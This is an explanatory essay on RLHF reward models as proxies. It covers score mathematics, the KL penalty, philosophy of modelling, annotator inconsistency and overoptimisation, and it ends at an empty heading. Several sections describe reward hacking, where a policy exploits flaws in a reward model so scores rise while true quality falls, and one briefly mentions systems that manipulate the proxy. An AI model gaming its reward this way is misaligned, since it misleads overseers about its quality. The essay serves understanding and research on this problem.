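# When learned proxies replace their targets and the target stops being checked

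## Targets, proxies and reward models

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a target, which is what a developer or institution actually wants but can't easily measure directly. A company that wants satisfied customers, for example, tracks survey scores. AI developers want answers that serve the user, but nobody can write that down as a formula, so they fit a neural network to human judgments of answers and train other models to score well on it. Either kind of proxy can replace its target, meaning that people keep raising the score but stop comparing it with the target.

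In *Dangers of Linking Pay to Customer Feedback*, Markey describes buying a luxury car from a salesman who showed him the survey that head office would send and circled two questions. The salesman explained that if even one customer gave him less than a 10 on either, he could lose his standing as a top seller, his access to the best cars and his chance of a bonus. The target is a satisfied customer and the proxy is the survey score. Markey had been happy with the purchase until then, so a 10 might well have been accurate, but a buyer who merely felt sorry for the salesman would have given the same score. Bain & Company, in *10s Are Good*, calls the practice "survey begging" and blames managers who tie pay to scores, because doing so draws attention away from what the company could learn from its customers.

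In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\*(x, y) for the true worth of an answer y to a prompt x, judged by what developers want. They distinguish it from the proxy reward used in its place to train an AI system. Nobody can observe r\*. They call the proxy misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from r\*.

### Training from human feedback

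The main method for building and using a learned proxy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on people usually being able to say which of two answers is better, even when they could never define a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, which also includes imitating example answers and practicing on problems that a program can check.

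1. A language model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A labeler, usually a contractor, reads both and marks the better one. The developer repeats this over many thousands of prompts.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score.
4. The developer trains the first model, now called the policy, against those scores. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

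*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an early and influential use of a reward model. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which is quicker than judging pairs one at a time because a ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts. The policy then went through 256,000 training episodes, each consisting of one prompt, one answer and one score. A reward model is practical for this because it can score any number of new answers with little effort, including answers that no person has read.

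### What a score means

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a 50 percent probability that labelers prefer A to B. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73 percent. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If labelers prefer A to B 73 times in 100, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

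Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the model scores A higher than B by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler chose A and 1.31 when the labeler chose B. Over many pairs, the total loss is lowest when the gaps between scores reproduce the labelers' odds.

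The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73 percent preference, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the data cannot determine a zero point and developers have to choose one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The InstructGPT team did the same with its labelers' demonstration answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set a zero point and also fixed the variance of the scores at 1. A score of 4 on such a scale has no meaning apart from the comparisons behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that a reward model is "not an absolute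 measurement device".

The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, since labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. This matters when developers use reward models to filter large pools of answers to many different prompts, because the arbitrary constants can determine which answers are kept. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models with and without information about the average rating of each prompt's answers. The version without this information ranked answers to a single prompt slightly better, getting 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3. But when both versions picked the top 30 percent of a mixed pool, the selection made without it had a human rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model can therefore do well on the kind of comparison it was trained on and still be worse at selecting answers across prompts.

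### The training objective and its penalty

In the last stage the training algorithm looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average score of the policy's answers − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely have written. The developer sets β, the weight of the penalty. (Adding 100 to every score would add 100 to this quantity for every possible policy, so the same policy would still come out best.)

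For a single answer, the deduction is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. Suppose training has made an answer a thousand times more probable. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the deduction is about 0.14. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.14 corresponds to a predicted preference of just 53 percent. At that setting, a slight edge in the reward model's estimate can outweigh a very large change in behaviour. A heavier penalty lowers the reward, which fell sharply when the researchers tried a β of 2.0 on their smallest model.

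*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it stops the policy's answers from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the scores can be trusted only for a limited range of answers. According to Lambert, most implementations still used the penalty as of 2026.

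The penalty compares the policy with an older model and brings in no new human judgment, so it does not check the target. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that a related kind of penalty guarantees a minimum gain in the true reward, but the penalty must be heavier when the correlation between proxy and true reward is weaker. A developer who wants to set β in a principled way therefore needs to know how strong that correlation is, which cannot be learned from the proxy's scores alone.

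### Where people leave the process

Human judgment enters RLHF through the comparisons, and after that every training step uses only the reward model. InstructGPT's last stage used 31,000 prompts "without any human labels". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, say more generally that the optimisation relies on reward models alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this tacitly assumes that the best policy by the learned score is also the best policy by the true one. Labelers' choices alone cannot establish that, because they cover only answers that existed when the labelers compared them. A developer can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, but the basic procedure collects preferences only once, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation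 in Iterated RLHF*.

Researchers also tend to use the reward model outside the training loop. The InstructGPT team used its scores to choose among versions of the imitation-trained models. The team also wanted an older model, GPT-3, as a baseline, so two researchers each spent an hour looking for the introductory text that would draw the best answers from it, and the team chose between their results by reward-model score. The team had reason to rely on the score, having found that it predicted human preferences better than the usual alternative did. For its main results, the team had people rate answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The researchers chose to do this human evaluation, which the training procedure did not require.

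Even the comparisons are only a proxy for the target. The labelers were not the users who wrote the prompts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they may have misread what a user intended. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The team also asked them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what it really cared about. The policy is therefore trained on a network's prediction of which answer a labeler would choose, and that choice depends on the labeler's reading of what the user wanted. When developers replace the labelers with an AI judge, as Wang and colleagues describe, the objective keeps the same form, but the policy learns from one model's approximation of another model's approximation of human values.

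### Three different faults

A proxy may be inaccurate from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme example of a score equal to the true reward with its sign reversed. Training against it would do harm, but not because a good proxy had become inaccurate. Milder inaccuracy is common. In the summarisation project, when an editor improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. The model had learned a bias towards length from its training data, before any policy had exploited that bias.

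A proxy may also be accurate until optimisation makes it inaccurate. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this case. They count a score as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the ordinary behaviour of some base policy, and they call it hacked if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes in ordinary traffic, where the two are correlated. Training a policy to maximise average speed breaks the correlation and makes commutes longer than they were under the base policy. In experiments on language models, quality similarly rises with the score at first and then falls.

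Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this second fault. It states that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Lambert also gives the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In this version, "target" means a number to hit, which is the proxy.

The remaining fault is that the people using a proxy stop checking it against its target, which can happen even when the proxy is accurate. A reward model could agree with human judges on every answer tested, and its developers could still have stopped testing. That would do no immediate harm, which is why it is hard to notice. The score rises in the same way whether or not the answers are improving, so a team that watches only the score will not see when the two diverge. Conversely, people may keep checking a proxy that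 is flawed. The researchers on the summarisation project knew about their reward model's bias towards length because they had looked for it, and developers can allow for a bias they know about.

A target goes unchecked through this neglect, not through inaccuracy or breakdown. The early history of RLHF offers some evidence of it. Lambert and colleagues observed in 2023 that finished language models were heavily scrutinized inside and outside companies, while the reward models used to train them had rarely been released or rigorously evaluated. Benchmarks for reward models have multiplied since 2024, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the common ones compare answers only within a single prompt. Passing a test on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show how the reward model will do on the answers a policy writes after another month of training. Philosophers of science met a version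 of the same problem well before reward models existed. Uskali Mäki's distinction between studying a model to learn about its target and studying it with no concern for the target describes the neglect more exactly.

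## What the philosophy of modelling says about reasoning through a stand-in

Philosophers of science use the term "surrogate reasoning", or "surrogative reasoning", for studying one thing in order to learn about another. A traveller does this when planning a route on a map, as does an engineer when testing a scale model of a wing. Chris Swoyer, who introduced the expression in 1991, explained it by shared structure. If the parts of the stand-in relate to one another as the parts of the target do, a person can reason about whichever is easier to handle and apply the conclusions to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out that, on a strict version of this idea, an inaccurate model would not be a model of its target at all.

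Later accounts allow for error, and a shared example makes them easier to compare. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling used dimes and pennies on a checkerboard to study how cities segregate. Each coin stands for a household, and the type of coin shows which of two ethnic groups the household belongs to. A household with too few neighbours of its own group moves to an empty square. Schelling found that the dimes and pennies form separate blocks even when households have only weak preferences about their neighbours and none wants a segregated city.

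In 1997, R.I.G. Hughes described this kind of reasoning in three steps. Denotation specifies what each part of the model represents, so a coin stands for a household and a square for a home. Demonstration is work on the model itself, here moving coins until no household wants to move. Interpretation applies the result to the world, here as the claim that weak preferences could segregate a real city. Hughes said little about how interpretation works, although the whole inference depends on it.

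Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* sets two minimum conditions for representation. People's use of the stand-in must direct an informed user to the target, and the stand-in must allow that user to draw specific conclusions about it. A salt shaker labelled "Chicago" would direct people to the city, but they couldn't draw any specific conclusions about Chicago from it. The checkerboard meets both conditions, even if nobody ever draws the conclusions and they would be false.

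In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, Contessa explains that users draw conclusions about a target by adopting an interpretation, which matches objects and relations in the stand-in with those in the target. An inference is valid if the interpretation allows it, and sound if its conclusion is also true. Contessa's example is a 1930s map of the London Underground, from which a reader can validly infer that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus. That was once true, but Victoria line trains now connect the two stations. The map has not changed, so the inference is still valid, but it is no longer sound.

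A wrong stand-in can therefore still represent its target, and an inaccurate reward model is still a proxy. But Suárez and Contessa both allow something to count as a representation even when nobody uses it to learn anything. A proxy that everyone had stopped checking would meet their conditions just as well as one that was checked constantly. To describe what is wrong when people stop checking, an account of representation has to include what they are trying to find out.

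### Surrogates and substitutes

*MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems* (Mäki 2009) gives an account of reasoning through a stand-in. An agent uses an object as the representative of a target, for some purpose and audience. This use raises genuine questions about whether the object resembles the target. The agent also supplies a commentary that identifies these components and fits them together.

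A model's purpose determines which resemblances matter. The number of coins and empty squares matters because segregation cannot develop unless the coins have room to move, but the coins' copper and the board's square shape are irrelevant. For Mäki, what matters most is whether the mechanism on the board resembles one in real cities. Whether a model resembles its target can be a genuine question even if the answer is no, but the model must have some realistic chance of resembling the target, and the resemblance must be relevant, since any two things are alike in countless ways.

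Part of the commentary on a model may appear in the published paper and part only in a seminar, and modellers adjust it to their audience. Schelling once wrote that his models merely illustrated the kind of analysis needed. Mäki suspects that he was playing down his ambitions so that critics would have less to attack. What people write about a model is therefore imperfect evidence of how they use it.

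Mäki then distinguishes inferences within a model from inferences about its target. When Schelling varies the starting positions to see whether segregation still appears, he learns about checkerboards. Mäki calls this exploration and considers it honourable scientific work. Conclusions about a target such as Detroit are easy to draw from a checkerboard but much harder to get right. The board shows that weak preferences could produce segregation, but finding out whether they did so in Detroit requires evidence from Detroit.

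A model serves as a surrogate while its users explore it in order to learn about the target. It becomes a substitute when exploration is the last stage, so that they study the model's properties and never ask about resemblance. Mäki describes a substitute as "a freely floating subject of inquiry". His title plays on two meanings of "miss". A modeller who misses the world, in the sense of longing for it, may try to reach it and fail, which Mäki calls a weak failure. A modeller who does not try has failed strongly. A model that someone compared with the world and found wanting therefore ranks above one that nobody compared. (Management accountants use the word surrogation for treating a measure as the thing it measures. Despite the similar name, that corresponds to Mäki's substitute.)

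Mäki warns that the charge of substitution can be disputed. An economist accused of it can reply that the model's link to reality is very indirect, or that the link will become clear in the long run. Other possible replies are that the model raises problems that can be solved with other models, or that studying it will yield useful tools. Any of these replies may be true, and Mäki expects such disputes to be hard to settle.

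The same person does not have to make both kinds of inference. Mäki considers it rather typical for some researchers only to explore a model while others compare it with the world, so that the community as a whole treats the model as a surrogate. The same could hold in an AI company where one team trains policies against a reward model and another has people judge the results. An engineer there who thinks only about the score has not necessarily turned the reward model into a substitute. But this depends on the evaluators' findings reaching the people who decide about training, because otherwise the two teams' work is separate and the company makes no inference from one to the other.

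Mäki also distinguishes a model's plausibility from its persuasiveness and its standing among researchers. Judging plausibility requires evidence about the target, but even a substitute model can be persuasive and well regarded. He argues that if researchers required only persuasiveness and good standing, their standard would be too weak to encourage anything better than substitute modelling. By the same reasoning, a reward model's wide adoption is not in itself evidence that its scores reflect what developers want.

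### Getting out of model-land

Mäki describes the condition but gives little advice on leaving it. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) address that problem with examples from weather, climate and economic forecasting. Model-land is their name for a hypothetical world where people evaluate models only against other models and assume that the best result in a simulation is also the best course in reality. Researchers have good reasons to stay there, since every quantity is well defined, the statistical methods are valid, and only computing power limits the supply of new results. Thompson and Smith call exploring its far reaches "a very productive career strategy".

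One sign of living in model-land is treating every failure, however large, as a reason to extend the existing model. Someone close to leaving it takes care to distinguish a real quantity from the model variable with the same name. This is difficult because forecasters often use the same words for both, so "household consumption" may mean what people buy or what a simulation outputs. "Reward" and "helpfulness" can cause the same confusion in AI training.

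The way out depends on the task. In what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, forecasters can repeatedly compare predictions with outcomes. A weather model that produces a forecast every six hours for five years leaves an archive of thousands of cases, which forecasters can use to learn when the model works. For example, today's weather models can run a year ahead, but a forecast that far out is less informative than a record of past temperatures for that time of year.

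In climate-like tasks, the outcome arrives too late to check the model, often long after the model has gone out of use. Experts then have to judge how far to trust the model and state that judgment openly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, did this in 2013 for global temperature in 2100. Its models gave a range that covered 90 percent of their results, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling in that range. Presenting the range at face value would also have been a judgment that the models were perfect.

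Thompson and Smith accept the use of models but object to using one merely because it is the best available, without asking whether it is adequate for the decision. In work with a network of humanitarian organisations, they found that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, early enough to release funds. For some other hazards they expect forecasts to add almost nothing, and in those cases they would advise aid workers to decide on other grounds.

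Scoring answers is largely a weather-like task. A developer can ask people to compare answers that the policy wrote this week and see how often the score predicted their choices. This check costs money but is feasible. But if the target is that a health assistant's advice leaves people healthier in ten years, no comparison made this week can show whether it will, and the developer needs something like the IPCC's explicit discount. Checking the scores with a second automatic grader does not lead out of model-land unless someone has compared that grader's judgments with people's.

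### What a reward model would stand for

Mäki's components can be filled in for a reward model, though less neatly than for the checkerboard.

| Component | Checkerboard city | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Schelling | The developer |
| Object | An imagined city, laid out with coins | A network that scores answers |
| Target | Segregation in real cities | What the developer wants from answers, which different developers describe differently |
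| Purpose | To show how segregation could arise | To train a policy, filter data or choose among models |
| Audience | Social scientists | The training team and readers of its reports |
| Commentary | Schelling's published remarks | Labeling instructions, papers and documentation |
| Question of resemblance | Does a similar mechanism operate in real cities? | Do answers with higher scores serve the target better? |

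Some commentaries identify the target explicitly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on proxy rewards, treats a reward learned through RLHF as an approximation of a true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. On this description, the true reward function is the reward model's target, and it makes sense to ask whether the model resembles it.

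The test of resemblance is less straightforward. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, sets out an account of models that includes a "key", a rule for translating properties of the model into properties of the target, as a map's scale translates centimetres into kilometres. The Bradley-Terry formula does this for a reward model by turning gaps between scores into predicted preferences. But it predicts only labelers' choices, and no comparable formula translates those choices into benefit for users. When developers test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, they check its scores against those choices. They still need other evidence that the choices indicate what they want.

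The size of that gap depends on why the developer consulted the labelers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that their judgments can play.

- **Extension.** Labelers apply the designers' own standards to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If the two disagree, the designers can simply overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Labelers help the designers find something out, either a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community thinks. The designers then have reason to revise their own opinion.
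- **Authority.** Labelers form a representative sample of the public and settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

How to test labelers depends on their role. If they extend the designers' standards, the designers can check them against reference answers they wrote themselves. Agreement among labelers is also informative in that case, as it is when labelers report facts, because people who apply one standard should converge. Agreement is a poor test when labelers represent a population, because real disagreement may be what the developer needs to record.

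Published work includes examples of more than one of these roles. The InstructGPT team said it was aligning its models to its own preferences as researchers, and it used 75 percent agreement with its own judgments as a soft cutoff for selecting labelers. In a 2022 project, Anthropic researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and the Anthropic project as evidence.

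Coyne also finds projects that mix the roles. InstructGPT's instructions asked labelers to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, which a labeler could judge by company policy, the community's standards or personal opinion. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. A reward model trained on such data predicts a blend of answers to different questions, so no single test of resemblance suits it. He also warns of misattribution, in which a company presents labelers' choices as independent judgments while keeping much of the control, so that responsibility for harmful outputs appears to shift away from the designers. He proposes dividing labeling into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A company could then leave factual accuracy to experts and a contested question of taste to a representative panel.

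### Is a reward model a representation at all?

All this assumes that a reward model stands for something, which Lambert and colleagues give a reason to doubt. They use the name "reward model" because it fits the network's role as an optimisation target "rather than an accurate representation of human values". Perhaps, then, a reward model is a tool for steering training, and it makes no sense to ask what it resembles.

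Philosophers disagree about scientific models in a similar way. Artefactualists, among them Tarja Knuuttila, treat models as tools and doubt that representation is what makes them informative. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Models and Representation*, accept that some models do not represent anything and that models have many functions besides representation. Sartori tries to reconcile the two camps. He holds that representation helps explain why models succeed in many contexts, but that it isn't necessary in all of them. He also holds that a representation is meant to be accurate but may not be.

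The objection is weaker than it seems. Lambert and colleagues deny that reward models are accurate, but an inaccurate representation is still a representation. Mäki's definition also allows practical purposes, not just purely scientific ones. Developers raise the score because they believe that higher-scoring answers are better, which is a claim about the target. A team could value its reward model only because policies trained with it turn out well, without making that claim. The reward model would then be purely a tool. But the team could know that the policies turn out well only by comparing their answers with what it wants, so it would have to check the policy instead of the reward model.

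Lambert and colleagues' history of RLHF explains why the tool view is so easy to adopt. RLHF took its optimisation methods from control theory, where engineers minimise a known quantity, such as the energy a machine uses. That quantity is often the objective itself, so there is nothing further to compare it with. The methods stayed much the same when developers applied them to language, but the number being optimised now came from a network fitted to human choices. Lambert and colleagues list, among the assumptions that came with the methods, that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. This is close to true by definition when the reward is the energy saved, but someone has to check it when the reward is a learned score.

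Another objection is that a reward model changes what it scores, because training against it alters the policy's answers. An Underground map has no such effect on the stations. Thompson and Smith suggest asking, for any model, whether the system it describes responds to its forecasts. Frigg and Nguyen assume that targets exist independently of their representations, but acknowledge that constructivist philosophers reject this.

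Training changes which answers the policy writes, but a high score from a network does not make an answer more useful to anyone. New answers make an old test out of date, just as the Victoria line made the old Tube map out of date, so the test has to be repeated. Frigg and Nguyen make a related point about constructivism, which is that even if representations partly create their targets, a model and its target remain different things, and people can still study how the two relate.

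The objection is stronger when the target itself changes. Lambert and colleagues note that human preferences drift over time, although the mathematics of reward assumes they are stable, and raise the possibility that talking to trained models affects users' moral judgments. Researchers can also change how people express preferences. Every RLHF algorithm assumes some rule by which people choose. It may assume that they compare the total reward collected in two stretches of behaviour, or the regret, meaning how far each stretch fell short of the best possible behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes teaching people to follow such a rule in one task and then collecting their preferences in another. Reward functions learned from these people led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from an untrained group.

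The researchers could tell that this was an improvement because they had a standard for optimal behaviour in the task. Chatbot developers have no such standard. If agreement between their reward model and their labelers rises, they can't tell from that alone whether the model has improved or the labelers have learned to judge the way the model predicts.

### Annotators without settled preferences

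A more basic worry is that labelers may have no preference for a reward model to capture. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, applies decades of survey research to this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same policy questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

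Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference may be sincere and still change with the wording. Measurement artefacts are another source of error, for example when a labeler misreads the task. Labelers may also interpret a criterion differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each of them twice would not reveal this difference, since both might answer consistently.

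The team looked for inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people rated answers or prompts on a 100-point scale. It found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36 percent) were. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were identical both times. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

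The researchers classified 25 of those 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not describe the whole dataset. They also counted a case as a non-attitude partly because its content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that greetings were classified that way.

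The PluriHarms results concern more serious content and include three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning in different words. In 71 percent of 281 observations, a person's two ratings were within 15 points, but in 17 percent they differed by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a rating of 0 to an equivalent request in other technical language. Because there were only three pairs, these rates could easily be different for other prompts.

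In PluriHarms, inconsistency did not average out over many labelers, as pure noise would. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models. They report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as the explanation.

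They conclude that alignment may involve a target that is "partially formed by the asking". How much this threatens the idea of a reward model as a surrogate depends on which of Coyne's roles the labelers have. If they extend the designers' standards, the target is what the designers want, which exists whether or not a labeler has an opinion, so a random answer is a measurement error. The same applies when labelers give evidence about facts. If labelers have authority, their decision may legitimately create the standard, as a vote creates a result. But a vote that would reverse under slightly different wording carries less weight. The threat is greatest when developers use labelers to find out what the public already prefers. Where the public has no preference, the score has nothing to resemble, so Mäki's question of resemblance is not genuine.

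A reward model can therefore have a target for some prompts and none for others, but it produces a score for all of them. Developers can find some of the prompts that have no target by showing labelers the same item twice, or in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because they allow this check, which few preference datasets do. In more widely used datasets, the same person seldom rates the same answer twice.

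### A test of substitute use

One can apply Mäki's distinction in practice by asking about decisions instead of attitudes. Almost any developer will agree that the score is not the goal. It is more revealing to ask both whether any finding about the target would change what is done with the proxy and whether anyone looks for such a finding.

Suppose the reward model's score has risen for a month, but people who compare this month's answers with last month's prefer the older ones. A team that treats its reward model as a surrogate can say what it would do, such as stop the training run, collect new comparisons or return to the earlier policy. It can also say who compares the answers and when they last did so. If the team would release the new policy regardless, its evaluations don't affect the decision. If it would act on bad results but has nobody looking for them, it is using the score as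 a substitute, even if it doesn't intend to.

The InstructGPT team did well on this test in at least one respect, because it based its decision to choose models by reward-model score on a comparison with human preferences. If that comparison had gone the other way, the team would have had no reason to choose models by those scores. The IPCC's experts also pass, since they compared the models with what they knew of the climate and then changed the probability they reported. A forecaster who responds to every failure by adding detail to the same model fails the test, because no finding could count against using the model, even if the forecaster looks at the evidence constantly.

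The test also limits the defences Mäki allows. Someone who expects a proxy's link to the target to become clear in the long run can say when, and what result would count against it. An engineer who leaves checking to another team can point to an occasion when that team's results reached the people in charge of training. Neither reply has to be elaborate. A small team with a modest product might reasonably compare a few hundred answers every few months.

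A proxy can pass this test and still be inaccurate. A team that checks the target regularly and is ready to act may miss a fault because it asks the wrong people or too few of them. A reward model that nobody checks fails the test, but it may keep agreeing with human judges for some time, depending on how hard the developer trains against it.

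## Why a proxy that passed its test fails under optimisation

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. This involves no training, so n alone measures how hard the developer is optimising.

Developers usually test a reward model on ordinary outputs, the ones a language model produces when nobody selects among them. Selection favours outputs with unusually high scores, and the test contains few of those. A reward model can therefore do well on the test but badly on the outputs people receive.

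### An example with rare exploits

Suppose 99 percent of a model's outputs have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, so their average is 0 and about 2 percent are above 2. The reward model scores all of these outputs correctly. The other 1 percent are exploits, which have some feature that the reward model badly overrates. Each exploit scores 5 but has a true value of −2.

This reward model is excellent by the usual measures. Its scores correlate with true value at 0.79, and it correctly ranks 98 percent of randomly drawn pairs.

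The chance that n outputs include no exploit is 0.99ⁿ, which is 96.1 percent for n = 4. In that case, the best of the four ordinary outputs has an expected value of 1.03. In the other 3.9 percent of cases, the developer gets an exploit, because an ordinary output almost never scores above 5. The expected true value is therefore 0.961 × 1.03 + 0.039 × (−2), or about 0.9. The same calculation for other values of n gives this table.

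| Outputs to choose from (n) | Chance of choosing an exploit | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 87% | 4.7 | −1.4 |

True value peaks at n = 13. At about n = 80, the chosen output is no better on average than a random one, and beyond that it is worse. The expected score rises throughout. This is overoptimisation, in which the developer selects so strongly for a high proxy score that the target gets worse while the score still improves.

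Which outputs people check matters more than how many they check. An audit of 100 random outputs would miss every exploit 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power 100), and if it did find one, a single bad output in 100 might look tolerable. But of 100 outputs selected at n = 64, about 47 would be exploits, and checking ten of those 100 outputs would find at least one exploit more than 99 percent of the time.

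The exploits are dangerous here because they are rare. If they made up more than about 22 percent of outputs, even choosing the better of two would do worse than taking one at random, but any small audit would find them. At 1 percent, they often escape the audit and do little harm at low n, so a developer gets good results and may see no reason to check again before increasing n.

### The founding experiment

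Measuring this effect in real systems takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. For each pair of answers, they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

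The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). For best-of-n selection this needs no measurement, because it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the divergence, and the starting policy's average gold score set to 0, the curves were:

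- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes. Both depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data behind it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero about 2.7 times as far out. (The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.)

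The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it held on the data they had not used to choose it. A developer who knew α and β for a given reward model could work out in advance where to stop optimising. But estimating α and β requires gold scores, which outside such an experiment would have to be human judgments.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. More data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

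The KL divergence penalty that developers commonly add to the training objective did not help in this experiment. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but its gold score at that distance was no better. The effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar effect, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

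The same pattern appears in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more strongly than it supports that exact formula.

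The main limitation of the 2022 experiment is that no people judged the answers. It measured how far a proxy diverges from the gold model that labeled its data, and the gold model may itself differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues say their experiment does not capture this additional source of overoptimisation. They also advise against extrapolating to systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

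### When quality rises, peaks or falls

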